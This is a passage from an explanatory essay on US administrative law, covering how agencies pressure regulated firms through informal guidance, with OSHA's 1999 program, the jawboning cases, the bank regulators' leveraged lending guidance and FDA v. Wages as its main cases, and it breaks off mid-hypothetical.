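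OSHA conceded that its directive was a rule, so it needed an exemption. To show that the rule was procedural, it defended the two halves of the program separately, arguing that the inspection plan alone did not tell employers how to behave and that the safety program alone was optional. Ginsburg insisted on reading them together because the prospect of inspection made the safety program hard to refuse.

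Ginsburg allowed that OSHA would have had a reasonable argument if employers had only been replacing an OSHA inspection with an equivalent one of their own. But participants had to do more than comply with existing law, so OSHA was changing what it expected of employers as well as how it checked on them. He also considered why the law distinguishes procedural rules from substantive ones. The program would affect safety practices at thousands of workplaces, so OSHA had a lot to learn from public comments, and OSHA had not claimed that it needed the freedom to organize its internal operations.

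OSHA then relied on the absence of a legal penalty. It reasoned that because rules with the force of law are substantive, a rule without that force must be procedural. Ginsburg replied that by the same logic, if all men are mortal, women must be immortal. The program would affect employers' interests in much the same way as a rule that explicitly required every employer to have a safety program.

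The remaining exemption was for policy statements, which must be tentative and leave officials free to decide individual cases. The program met neither requirement, because OSHA had already decided to inspect every employer that stayed out and acknowledged in its brief that field inspectors had no discretion about this.

The court vacated the program but left OSHA free to adopt it again after notice and comment. It did not decide the business groups' separate claim that the inspections would violate the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. EHS Today's *Court Rules Against OSHA's CCP* reported that a manufacturers' association celebrated the end of "ambush rulemaking". Labor Secretary Alexis Herman said OSHA would keep targeting the most dangerous workplaces, which the ruling did not prevent. The ruling did matter to other agencies. EPA and the FDA were among those that had tried to replace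 inspections with cooperative programs, according to Government Executive's *Court shoots down OSHA reform program* (1999).

### When an incentive becomes coercion

Regulators often reward good conduct. In the same directive, OSHA promised lower fines to employers who showed good faith, and few people would call that coercive. One test for telling an incentive from a threat is whether an employer that refuses ends up worse off than if OSHA had never made the offer.

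Suppose a factory had a 20% chance of inspection before the program. If refusing left the chance at 20% and joining cut it to 5%, the program would have given the factory an option without making it worse off. OSHA instead raised the chance to 100% for employers that refused. The court noted that OSHA might have inspected some of these workplaces anyway, but did not say OSHA would have inspected them all. Many employers that joined would therefore have accepted new duties to avoid a burden the program had created.

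An agency could manipulate this comparison by announcing inspections for everyone and offering relief a year later, when the relief would look like purely a benefit. So what the agency asks for in return also matters. OSHA asked for measures that it could normally impose only through rulemaking. If it had offered fewer inspections to employers that proved they were obeying existing law, it would have been asking only for what it could already demand. The court did not say whether it would have upheld a milder offer that left employers who refused with their ordinary odds of inspection.

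The program relied on most of the 11,500 employers giving in. If most had refused, OSHA would have had about two years to carry out thousands of inspections that could each take weeks. But each employer had to decide alone and could not count on the others to refuse.

### Threats aimed at speech

The OSHA ruling was about how agencies make rules. The First Amendment restricts officials more directly when they use informal pressure to suppress speech. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission that sent book distributors lists of publications it considered objectionable for people under 18, including *Peyton Place*. Max Silverstein & Sons, the wholesaler for most of the state, received at least 35 notices. The commission usually thanked Silverstein in advance for its cooperation and reminded it of the commission's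 duty to recommend prosecutions. Local police also received the lists, and an officer usually visited to ask what Silverstein had done. Silverstein stopped selling the listed books and returned unsold copies to the publishers.

Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice. Justice William Brennan accepted that Silverstein would have broken no law by ignoring it. But he wrote that people "do not lightly disregard public officers' thinly veiled threats" of prosecution, and the trial court had found that Silverstein's compliance was not voluntary. The Supreme Court held that the state was running an unconstitutional system of informal censorship, with no hearing for publishers and no review by a judge. Four publishers had brought the case, and Brennan explained that they had to be able to sue because a distributor that loses a few titles rarely has enough at stake to go to court.

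*National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who ran New York's Department of Financial Services. The department regulates insurers, and it had found that some insurance endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA) broke state law. According to the NRA's complaint, Vullo met privately with executives at the insurer Lloyd's in February 2018 and told them she would be less interested in pursuing unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent guidance letters encouraging insurers and banks to review their relationships with such groups. Lloyd's cut its ties with the NRA a few weeks later.

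The Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's claim to proceed. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten to use the state's power to punish its speech. Courts ask whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat. They consider the official's authority, choice of words, any mention of consequences and the recipient's reaction, but no single factor is decisive.

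The justices also thought it made no difference whether Vullo had threatened or offered an inducement. An official who offers to "look the other way" exerts much the same pressure as one who threatens to prosecute, because either official can decide whether to prosecute. An agency therefore can't make a threat lawful by presenting it as an offer of leniency, at least when the target is speech.

Lakier (2026), in *Enforcing the First Amendment in an Era of Jawboning*, reads the decision as a ban on any deliberate use of threats or promised benefits to suppress speech, however small or ineffective. Some lower courts had required pressure strong enough to overwhelm the recipient. Lakier worries that these courts may not change course, since the Supreme Court did not expressly reject their rulings. The Court also endorsed a flexible list of factors, so a cautious judge could still find that a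 mild hint was only persuasion.

These cases limit regulatory pressure only when it targets speech. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson stressed in a separate opinion that coercion alone does not violate the First Amendment, since governments often enforce the law by threatening penalties. Informal pressure on private companies is commonly called "jawboning," and an early example that Lakier gives had nothing to do with speech. President Kennedy threatened steel companies with antitrust investigations and the loss of Pentagon contracts to stop them from raising prices. *Bantam Books* and *Vullo* would not help a steelmaker facing such threats, or an AI developer pressed to submit a model for testing, unless officials were trying to punish or suppress speech.

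### Proving who caused the harm

In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), decided less than a month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court's majority ruled against the plaintiffs without considering whether officials had coerced anyone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal officials had urged social media companies to remove posts the officials considered misinformation. One White House official, unhappy with Facebook, wrote that "we have been considering our options on what to do about it." Two states and five social media users asked for a court order to stop the pressure. Six of the nine justices held that none of them had standing, the right to bring a case. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a court can remedy.

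The Court wanted evidence that a particular official had pressed a particular platform about a topic before that platform restricted a plaintiff's posts on it. This was hard to show because the platforms had their own reasons to remove posts. Facebook had expanded its COVID-19 policy in early February 2021, before White House officials began contacting it. Platforms also told officials several times that a post did not break their rules. Jill Hines, a healthcare activist, had the best evidence of any plaintiff, but Facebook had started restricting her before almost all of its contacts with the White House and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The pressure had also eased by the time she sued in 2022, so she could not show that it was likely to harm her again.

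The plaintiffs failed even though the trial court had let them gather extensive evidence from the government. The publishers in *Bantam Books* had an easier task because Silverstein's side testified that it had pulled the books to avoid a court case. The problem hardly arose in the OSHA case, since trade groups sued on behalf of the pressured employers.

The NRA faced a different obstacle because it sought damages for past pressure. In July 2025, a unanimous appeals court panel held that Vullo had qualified immunity, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). This doctrine protects officials from damages unless they broke clearly established law. Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025) reported that the panel pointed to the "markedly attenuated link" between enforcing the law against insurers and harming the NRA's speech. The Supreme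 Court refused to hear the case again in February 2026, according to SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2026).

The NRA won an important ruling on informal coercion but recovered nothing from Vullo. The ruling may make it harder for the next official to claim that the law was unclear. But a plaintiff who sues over past pressure may still lose because the official is immune, and getting a court to stop future pressure requires showing that it is likely to continue.

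### Pressure that is not in writing

OSHA's opponents had an unusually easy case because the agency had published the injury rate that put a workplace on the list, the odds of inspection and the consequence of refusing. It had also stated in writing that it wanted leverage. The court did not need to interpret an official's tone or reconstruct a private meeting, and it could rule while the program was still on hold.

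Suppose instead that an OSHA official had called one factory and hinted that a new safety program would keep inspectors away. In court, the factory would have had to prove what the official said and that it was a threat. If an inspection followed, the factory would also have had to prove that its refusal was the cause, while OSHA could have cited the factory's injury rate as the reason. The factory might not have been able to use the argument that won in 1999 either, because notice and comment applies to rules, and a court might not treat a remark to one company as a rule.

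Lakier points out that informal pressure is much easier to hide than formal action, which makes it hard to say how common such pressure is. An agency that deals with only a handful of large companies could run a program by telephone, which OSHA could hardly have done with 11,500 employers.

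## Leveraged lending guidance and its effect on banks

OSHA seldom visited employers, so it had to threaten them with inspections. Bank regulators examine every bank regularly and keep most of their findings confidential, so a bank that ignores their guidance will soon have to explain itself to them in private. In March 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued guidance on lending to heavily indebted companies. Economists later measured how banks responded, so this case provides rare evidence of how non-binding guidance affects behavior.

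### What the regulators advised

A leveraged loan goes to a company that has a lot of debt relative to its earnings, or will once it borrows. The money often pays for a buyout or an acquisition. Banks typically arrange these loans and sell much of them to other investors, so a bank can earn a fee on a weak loan and pass most of the risk to them. If the buyers disappear, as they did in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, the bank is left holding loans it had planned to sell.

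In their *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), the regulators compared a company's debt with its EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). Total debt above four times EBITDA, or senior debt above three times, was one common sign of a leveraged loan. The regulators wrote that total debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". Examiners also commonly looked for evidence that a borrower could repay all its senior secured debt, or half of its total debt, within five to seven years.

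The regulators had published a draft in 2012 and received 16 comment letters, most of them supportive. Some banks and trade groups feared that the numbers would be treated as "bright lines". The regulators responded by presenting the repayment measure as an example, but they kept the debt ratios. Banks therefore had more say than the companies subject to EPA's monitoring guidance or OSHA's program.

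The regulators said the guidance was "not being adopted as a rule", but they gave it a compliance date two months after publication and called its contents "minimum expectations". They estimated that 75 institutions would spend about 86,000 hours setting up the necessary policies and another 78,000 hours a year maintaining them. These estimates suggest that the regulators expected banks to follow the guidance, but they do not prove that it was binding, because agencies have to make such estimates for voluntary paperwork too.

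### How examiners used the guidance

In November 2014, the regulators answered 26 of the banks' many questions in *FAQs for Implementing March 2013 Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. They denied that debt of six times EBITDA was a bright line and promised to consider every aspect of a loan.

Other answers were much firmer. Examiners rate a sound loan a "pass" and give a weaker one a rating such as "special mention" or "substandard". The regulators wrote that they had criticized banks for making leveraged loans that did not deserve a pass, and that a bank's policies should deter such loans. This applied even if the bank planned to sell the whole loan. Examiners would read each bank's policies and test individual transactions to see how well the bank had implemented the guidance.

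No law stopped a bank from lending at seven times EBITDA. But if examiners refused to pass the loan, the bank risked criticism and possibly a lower examination rating for unsafe and unsound practices, according to *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, a history of the episode by the law firm White & Case. Regulators can enforce the ban on unsafe and unsound banking with or without guidance. A bank that expected examiners to apply that ban in line with the 2013 guidance had good reason to follow it.

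### What banks and other lenders did

Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, studied leveraged lending by banks and by nonbanks, which do not take deposits and which bank regulators mostly do not supervise. They found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after the regulators issued clarifications in 2014. Separate research on large shared loans also found that regulated banks' share of new term loans to riskier companies fell notably only after those clarifications.

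Banks had the benchmarks for about 20 months and largely carried on as before. They may not have understood what the regulators wanted until they read the answers. The LSTA, a trade association for the loan market, gives another explanation, which is that "publicized punishments" in 2014 convinced bankers to conform more strictly. The answers and the punishments came in the same year, so it is hard to say how much each contributed, but publishing the guidance was clearly not enough by itself.

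The regulators addressed the guidance to every institution they supervised that made leveraged loans, but the response was concentrated among the most closely supervised banks. Supervisory pressure seems the most likely reason for most of this pattern, because banks would probably have responded more evenly if they had just found the advice persuasive. Big banks also made most of these loans and so had the most to cut, which may explain part of the pattern.

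Much of the leveraged lending moved to nonbanks, and Kim and colleagues found that the guidance triggered the move. They did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending standards, so the loans did not obviously get worse. But nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new lending. If so, banks were still financing leveraged companies indirectly.

A bank is usually safer lending to a fund than directly to the fund's borrowers, because the fund's own investors take the first losses. But the bank and its examiners also know less about those borrowers. The guidance reduced large banks' own leveraged lending, but there is much weaker evidence that it achieved the regulators' other aim of protecting the wider financial system from badly made loans.

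### Why firms follow guidance they could refuse

Lending data can show that banks changed course but not what their managers were thinking. In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*, the law professor Nicholas Parrillo took a more direct approach, interviewing 135 people about guidance that was supposed to leave both the agency and the public free to depart from it. He conducted the interviews for the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work. Parrillo (2018) told a House committee that the interviewees came from a range of agencies, industries and nongovernmental organizations.

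A firm that needs an agency's approval has an incentive to follow the agency's guidance. Even if another approach is just as good, the firm could lose months proving it while a competitor gets to market. Power plants seeking state permits were in this position. Banks that want to merge are too, because regulators consider their examination records.

Continuous monitoring creates a similar incentive even when a firm has no application pending. An examiner who visits regularly has many chances to find fault, and few firms comply perfectly with everything. Monitored firms also want to stay on good terms with the regulator, since a bank that wins an argument over one loan may find the examiner less willing to give it the benefit of the doubt on the next.

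Some of the pressure comes from a firm's own employees. Companies in regulated industries hire compliance staff to keep them out of trouble, and a compliance officer who recommends following the guidance rarely gets blamed. If she approves departing from it and the regulator objects, she may have to defend that decision to her boss. Over time, a firm can start treating guidance as a requirement even if no official has insisted on it.

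Parrillo also found that officials often apply guidance rigidly because exceptions take time to consider, and officials must then explain to other firms why they did not get one. Following the document is quicker and avoids accusations of favoritism. Contrary to critics' suspicions, officials generally did not issue guidance in order to coerce firms without the trouble of making a rule. OSHA's open talk of leverage looks unusual by comparison.

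The interviews are limited evidence because firms have reason to exaggerate the pressure on them, officials have reason to deny bad motives, and 135 conversations cannot show how common each incentive is across the government. But the explanation fits the banking evidence well, since the most closely supervised banks responded most. It also means courts are right to look at the practical effect of guidance rather than officials' motives.

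### When Congress can overturn guidance

Critics of the leveraged lending guidance found that they could attack it through the Congressional Review Act of 1996, without a bank having to sue its supervisor. The Act requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect. Congress may then overturn the rule by joint resolution, which needs the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A simple majority of the Senate can pass the resolution because opponents cannot filibuster it. The bank regulators had never submitted their guidance because they did not think it was a rule.

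In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the leveraged lending guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. In *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2017), the GAO concluded that it was.

The GAO still agreed with the regulators that the guidance was a general statement of policy that created no "binding norm", and it quoted Judge MacKinnon's 1974 opinion on natural gas to explain the term. But the Act borrows a very broad definition of "rule" from the Administrative Procedure Act, which covers nearly any agency statement about the future that is meant to "implement, interpret, or prescribe law or policy". Policy statements fit that definition even though agencies may issue them without notice and comment. The Act's sponsors said in 1996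 that they meant to include them.

The regulators objected that the guidance was neither legally binding nor final and did not substantially affect anyone's rights. The GAO replied that a document can lack all these features and still be a rule, so it did not need to investigate how examiners behaved. It based its opinion on the guidance and on letters from the regulators' lawyers. White & Case cites reports, raised at a House hearing in February 2018, that some examiners had told banks to treat the guidance as binding and had formally warned banks that departed from it.

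Congress normally has 60 legislative days after a rule becomes final to overturn it (LSTA, 2017). The guidance was more than four years old, but the regulators had never submitted it to Congress, so its opponents could argue that the 60 days had not started. If Congress had overturned it, the regulators could not have issued anything substantially similar without a new law.

Congress never did so, but in 2018 it used the same route to overturn a consumer regulator's 2013 bulletin on discrimination in car loans, after the GAO had issued a similar opinion about that bulletin. The threat to the leveraged lending guidance was therefore serious.

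Congress can review guidance that judges will not, such as the mining guidance that the D.C. Circuit declined to review. It can overturn guidance it considers bad policy, without anyone having to prove that the guidance is coercive. But this process does not help a small bank with a strong legal argument and no support in Congress, or a member of the public who thinks the guidance is too weak.

### From the 2018 statement to the partial withdrawal

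The regulators began to play down the guidance, but neither submitted it to Congress nor withdrew it. In February 2018 Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell emphasized to Congress that the guidance was not binding. Joseph Otting, who ran the OCC, said banks were entitled to make leveraged loans if they had enough capital and managed the risks.

That September, the three regulators and two other agencies issued a general statement on supervisory guidance. They wrote that they "do not take enforcement actions based on supervisory guidance" and that examiners would not criticize a bank for "violating" it. They also planned to use fewer numerical thresholds. Two banking associations petitioned for a formal rule, and in 2021 the regulators adopted one that bound them to these principles.

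The 2021 rule addresses the most obvious abuse, but an examiner can still call a loan unsafe and unsound without mentioning the guidance. If the examiner learned what "unsafe" means from that guidance, the bank may not notice much difference. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) reports that members of the House Financial Services Committee complained in November 2025 that examiners had continued to enforce the leveraged lending guidance despite the GAO's opinion and the new rules. The members were not neutral, since they wanted the guidance withdrawn, and their complaint is difficult to check because examinations are confidential.

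On December 5, 2025, the OCC and FDIC (2025) rescinded both the guidance and the 2014 answers, calling them "overly restrictive" and blaming them for driving leveraged lending to nonbanks. They also cited the failure to submit the guidance to Congress. They replaced the two documents with eight general principles that set no debt ratios and let each bank define leveraged loans for itself. Examiners will still review how banks make these loans. The two regulators promised to put any further guidance through notice and comment.

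The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC in rescinding the guidance, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *OCC and FDIC Rescind Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2025) noted. In July 2026, the Federal Reserve's website still carried *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (2013), the letter that sent the guidance to its examiners and banks, with no notice of withdrawal. The Federal Reserve supervises the parent companies of banks, while the OCC supervises national banks. In a large banking group, the bank's regulator could therefore have dropped the guidance while the parent company's regulator had not.

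The OCC and FDIC were probably right that the guidance pushed some lending out of banks, since Kim and colleagues found the same. But nonbank lending kept growing after regulators began backing away from the guidance in 2018, so the guidance cannot be the only cause. Withdrawing it may not bring the loans back. Martin Gruenberg, a former FDIC chair, pointed out that some nonbank lenders are highly leveraged and deeply connected to banks, according to Banking Dive.

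Regulators now worry about those connections too. Private credit is lending to companies by investment funds rather than banks. Bank lending to these funds has grown over the past decade, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston report described in *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026). *Private-credit worries spur Fed review* (DiMauro, 2026) reported that by October 2026 the Federal Reserve was asking Morgan Stanley, Barclays and other banks how they valued private-credit loans and how much they stood to lose.

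## The FDA's vaping guidance and the right to rely on it

Two sellers of flavored vaping liquid wanted a court to hold the FDA to its own guidance, which they believed they had followed. The power companies, employers and banks in the earlier cases had instead complained that guidance left them no real choice but to obey. In April 2025, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected most of the sellers' case.

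People who rely on what a US agency tells them have little protection. A court may make the agency explain why it changed its position, or cancel a penalty for breaking a rule nobody could have known about, but it will almost never make the agency follow its earlier advice.

### What the FDA told applicants

Under a 2009 law, a company may not sell a new tobacco product until the FDA authorizes it. The FDA must refuse unless the company shows that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The agency weighs the chance that the product will help smokers quit against the chance that it will lead other people, especially teenagers, to take up nicotine. In 2016 the FDA extended this system to e-cigarettes, most of which were already on sale without authorization. After several changes, the deadline for applications became September 9, 2020.

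The law gave applicants little indication of what evidence would persuade the FDA. It lets the FDA accept "well-controlled investigations" or any other valid scientific evidence that the agency finds sufficient. *Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C. v. Food & Drug Administration* (Oldham, 2024), an appeals court opinion that the Supreme Court later threw out, recounts the FDA's attempts to explain what it wanted. At a public meeting in October 2018, the FDA told companies that it required no specific studies. In June 2019 it issued 52 pages of guidance, in which it wrote twice that it did not generally expect applicants to conduct long-term studies. E-cigarettes were too new for much data to exist. Applicants could use surveys, or published research on other products if they explained why it applied to their own.

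The FDA also warned in the 2019 guidance that it considered literature reviews "a less robust form of support" and that laboratory work and other nonclinical studies would generally not be enough on their own.

The FDA was more definite about marketing plans, which describe how a company will keep its products away from minors. In a proposed rule in September 2019, it called these plans "critical" to its judgment of who would use a product. In 2020 it announced that it would focus enforcement on flavored e-cigarettes with small cartridges, which teenagers can easily hide.

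### What the companies filed and why the FDA refused

Wages and White Lion Investments, which trades as Triton Distribution, and a company called Vapetasia sell bottled liquid for refilling larger devices. Their flavors have names like "Rainbow Road" and "Crème Brulee", according to Howe in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. Both applied on the day of the deadline. They had pooled money with similar firms to pay for research and relied heavily on a review of the scientific literature. Vapetasia added a survey in which 83% of respondents said e-cigarettes had helped them quit smoking. Their marketing plans included age checks, purchase limits, and mystery shoppers to test retailers.

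More than 500 companies submitted applications covering over 6.5 million products. In July 2021, FDA staff wrote an internal memo on how to review them all. They would treat an application as having a "fatal flaw" if it contained neither a randomized controlled trial, which assigns people to different products by chance, nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. A second memo in August allowed for other kinds of study, but the FDA rescinded it eight days later.

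On August 26 the FDA announced its first refusals, covering 55,000 flavored products, and described the evidence it had wanted to see. Triton and Vapetasia asked for time to run new studies. The FDA refused their applications in mid-September without responding to that request. Three weeks later, it finished the rule on what applications had to contain.

The FDA's main reason was that fruit and dessert flavors attract young people, so the companies had to show that these flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored liquid did. It found no reliable evidence of this in either application. It also said it had not evaluated the marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency".

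### Why the Fifth Circuit sided with the companies

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, overturned the refusals in January 2024 by ten votes to six. Judge Oldham accused the FDA of sending manufacturers on "a wild goose chase". The FDA had told them that they probably wouldn't need long-term studies, then rejected their applications for lacking evidence of how smokers' behavior changed "over time". The FDA said it would have considered other kinds of evidence, but Oldham could not tell what would have satisfied it.

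The FDA's lawyers replied that the guidance was full of qualifications and had never guaranteed success. Oldham answered with a 2020 case about EPA, which had generally let scientists with EPA grants sit on its advisory committees. The D.C. Circuit required EPA to explain why it had abandoned this policy, even though the only written source that the court cited for it was a heavily qualified report by EPA's inspector general. On this view, an agency that writes "in general" has still taken a position and must explain why it later abandons that position.

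### What an agency must do when it changes course

A US court can set aside an agency decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", which in practice means one the agency has not reasonably explained. Judges have long applied this standard to unexplained reversals. In *Wages*, Justice Samuel Alito organized the case law into two questions. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it knew it was changing course, gave good reasons, and considered any serious reliance on the old policy. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Summer 2025 Fourth Edition Update Memo* (2025), a supplement for law teachers, excerpts the opinion.

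Alito took much of this from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). For years, the Federal Communications Commission had not punished broadcasters for a single passing expletive. In 2004 it decided that one could be enough, and it later applied the new policy to two live awards shows on Fox. The Supreme Court upheld the change because the commission had acknowledged it and given reasons. An agency does not have to prove that its new policy is better than the old one, but it must explain itself more fully if the new policy contradicts its earlier findings of fact or if people have relied heavily on the old one.

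The Labor Department failed this test in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016). For decades it had treated service advisors, who sell repairs at car dealerships, as exempt from overtime pay. In 2011 it reversed itself with almost no explanation. Dealers had built their pay systems around the exemption and could owe back pay. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should not defer to the new regulation. Two years later it interpreted the statute itself and sided with the dealers.

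The fullest account of reliance comes from *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). Since 2012, the government had let about 700,000 people who came to the country unlawfully as children stay and work for renewable two-year periods. The department moved to end the program in 2017. Its lawyers argued that nobody was entitled to rely on the program because its founding memo disclaimed any legal rights. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that the disclaimer might weaken participants' claims, but held that the department still had to consider them. Participants had started degrees, careers and families. The department should have asked how much they had relied on the program, weighed that against its reasons for ending it, and considered gentler options, such as more time for people partway through a course or medical treatment. After doing so, it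 could still have ended the program.

An agency therefore has to consider the people who relied on its guidance, but it does not have to protect them. If it fails to consider them, a court will usually send the decision back to the agency, which may reach the same result with better reasons.

### Why the Supreme Court sided with the FDA

In *Wages*, most of the companies' arguments failed on the first question. Alito read the same guidance as Oldham and found it "largely noncommittal". The FDA had told companies that they might not need a trial or a long-term study, but also that any substitute had to be rigorous and relevant to their own products. It had never promised to accept a particular kind of evidence. Alito acknowledged that companies may have expected the FDA to apply a less demanding standard.

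The companies' evidence was also weak. Their own literature review concluded that the evidence was insufficient to tell whether flavors help people quit smoking, and the FDA did not think Vapetasia's survey was adequately tied to the company's flavored products. Even a court that read the guidance generously could have upheld a refusal on this evidence.

The FDA's case was weaker on its demand for a comparison with tobacco-flavored products, because it had never asked for that exact comparison and in 2019 had given applicants some freedom to choose what to compare. Alito called the demand a "natural consequence" of the FDA's earlier focus on flavors and on comparisons between products. He also noted that the companies had tried to make this comparison in their applications, which suggested that they had understood what the FDA wanted.

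The companies also argued that the FDA's 2020 focus on cartridges had led them to expect easier treatment for bottled liquid. Alito replied that the FDA had never declared other products safe from enforcement. He added that even if the agency had changed its position, a guess about how it would use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. He contrasted the companies with the car dealers in *Encino*, who had relied on the Labor Department's policy for decades. The FDA was only beginning to regulate e-cigarettes, so nobody could have relied on its policy for long. AI developers, like companies in any newly regulated industry, will have the same difficulty showing long reliance.

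The "fatal flaw" memo was the companies' best evidence that the FDA had secretly adopted a stricter standard. But the FDA maintained that its staff had not used the memo to decide applications. Courts presume that officials act properly unless a challenger makes a strong showing of bad faith, and the companies had not made one.

The exception was marketing plans, where the FDA no longer disputed that it had changed its position by ignoring plans it had called critical. It argued that the error was harmless because it had reviewed very similar plans from other companies and refused them anyway. The Supreme Court decided that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong standard to reject this argument and told it to reconsider. Less than three weeks later, the Court also vacated a ruling against the FDA in another company's case, SWT Global Supply's, and sent it back for reconsideration in light of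 *Wages*.

Oldham and Alito disagreed mainly about what counts as a position. Oldham asked what applicants would reasonably have understood from several years of advice, while Alito looked for a specific commitment that the FDA had broken. Alito's approach gives agencies a reason to be vague, since an agency that never commits to anything doesn't have to explain itself when it acts against people's expectations. In *Regents*, the policy was clear, so the disclaimer did not excuse the department. The FDA's qualifications helped it more because they left its policy unclear.

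There is a reasonable case for Alito's approach. Like the gas regulator in 1974, the FDA had no duty to publish its thinking, and it might have kept quiet if every cautious suggestion bound it. Agencies can generally set standards by deciding individual cases, which may take fewer resources than writing rules or guidance. In *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages & White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, Hall expects that the FDA might do more of this. Companies would then have to work out the agency's standards from its decisions about their competitors.

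Hall also notes that the Court did not clearly distinguish guidance from regulations when it applied the doctrine. Modern FDA guidance carries a notice that it binds neither the agency nor the public. It is unclear how much weight judges will give that notice when the guidance itself is definite.

### Why estoppel against the government almost never works

The companies were asking for a better explanation or a new decision. Someone who pleads estoppel goes further and asks the court to make the government act as it said it would. Estoppel claims can succeed between private parties. The Supreme Court has never upheld one against the federal government, but it has declined to rule them out entirely.

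In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947), two Idaho farmers told their local federal crop insurance committee that they were replanting failed winter wheat fields with spring wheat. The committee assured them that the whole crop qualified. After a drought destroyed most of it, the government refused to pay because a published regulation excluded replanted land. The Supreme Court ruled for the government, five to four. It held that the regulation bound the farmers whether or not they had read it, and that the committee could not waive it. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the *Federal Register*.

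In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), a nonprofit that provided health care in people's homes asked the insurance company that processed its Medicare claims whether it could bill Medicare for staff whose salaries a federal grant already covered. The insurer wrongly said yes, and the government later demanded about $71,000 back. The Court thought the nonprofit should have asked the government itself for a written answer. It also saw little injury to the nonprofit, which was only returning money it should never have received.

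Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, had a more sympathetic case. He asked Navy personnel staff how much he could earn without losing his disability pension, and they gave him an outdated limit. He relied on it, earned too much and lost six months of payments. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), the Court held that he could not recover them, because the Constitution forbids paying money from the Treasury unless Congress has authorized it.

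These cases all rest on the idea that an official should not be able to change the law by giving bad advice. If a clerk's mistake could entitle someone to a pension, the clerk would in effect be spending money that Congress had refused to spend. In *Richmond*, the Court also worried that agencies would stop answering questions if every wrong answer could cost them money. These are serious reasons, but they leave people who tried to find out the rules to bear the consequences of the government's mistakes. English courts are more willing to protect such people, under the doctrine of legitimate expectation.

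Estoppel would hardly have helped Triton and Vapetasia. Congress ordered the FDA to refuse any product that a company has not shown to be appropriate for protecting public health, and a misleading presentation at a public meeting could not override that order.

Congress can protect reliance on agency guidance by creating a safe harbor. For example, employers have a defense against claims for unpaid overtime if they relied in good faith on certain written interpretations from the Labor Department, even if a court later finds those interpretations wrong.

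### Fair notice as a defense against penalties

Courts are more protective when an agency wants to punish someone. Under the fair notice doctrine, which comes from the constitutional guarantee of due process, an agency may not penalize a party for breaking a rule that the party could not have identified beforehand.

EPA fined General Electric $25,000 for adding a distillation step, which the agency decided its rules did not allow, before burning waste from old electrical transformers that contained PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit accepted EPA's reading of the rules but canceled the fine because the rules were unclear and EPA's own offices had disagreed about what they meant. The court asked whether a company acting in good faith could have identified the agency's standard with "ascertainable certainty" from its rules and public statements.

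In another of Oldham's examples, regulators tried to make Chrysler recall 91,000 cars. A safety standard required seat belt anchors to withstand a pull test, but it did not specify where to place the metal block that stood in for a passenger's pelvis. Chrysler put the block against the seat back, as in the regulators' diagram, and the cars passed. They failed when the block was farther forward. The regulators had published a statement that cars must pass in every position the standard left open, but the D.C. Circuit found it too general to give Chrysler fair notice.

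The Supreme Court used similar reasoning in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham* (2012). Drug company sales representatives sued for overtime, and the Labor Department supported them in court briefs with a new reading of its regulations. The industry had treated these workers as exempt for decades, and the department had never objected. The Court refused to defer to the new reading because it would have exposed the industry to massive liability for conduct that predated its announcement. The Court then interpreted the law itself and ruled for the company.

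The Fox dispute shows how fair notice differs from the rules on when an agency may change its policy. In 2009 the Court allowed the commission to adopt its stricter policy on expletives. In 2012 the Court threw out the commission's findings against Fox because the broadcasts had aired before the policy changed. The commission could still enforce the new policy against later broadcasts.

Oldham wanted to extend this protection to companies that were refused permission to sell, since a refusal could put them out of business. Older D.C. Circuit cases about radio licenses gave him some support. Alito did not adopt that approach. He treated the fair notice complaint, like the others, as a concern about agencies misleading people, and he answered it with the change-in-position doctrine. After *Wages*, fair notice will probably help a company facing a fine more than one whose application has failed.

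### A company that follows draft guidance

Suppose the FDA publishes draft guidance on a new type of painkiller, saying that a six-month trial will usually be enough. A company spends $20 million on a six-month trial. The FDA then decides that six months is too short to detect addiction and refuses to approve the drug.

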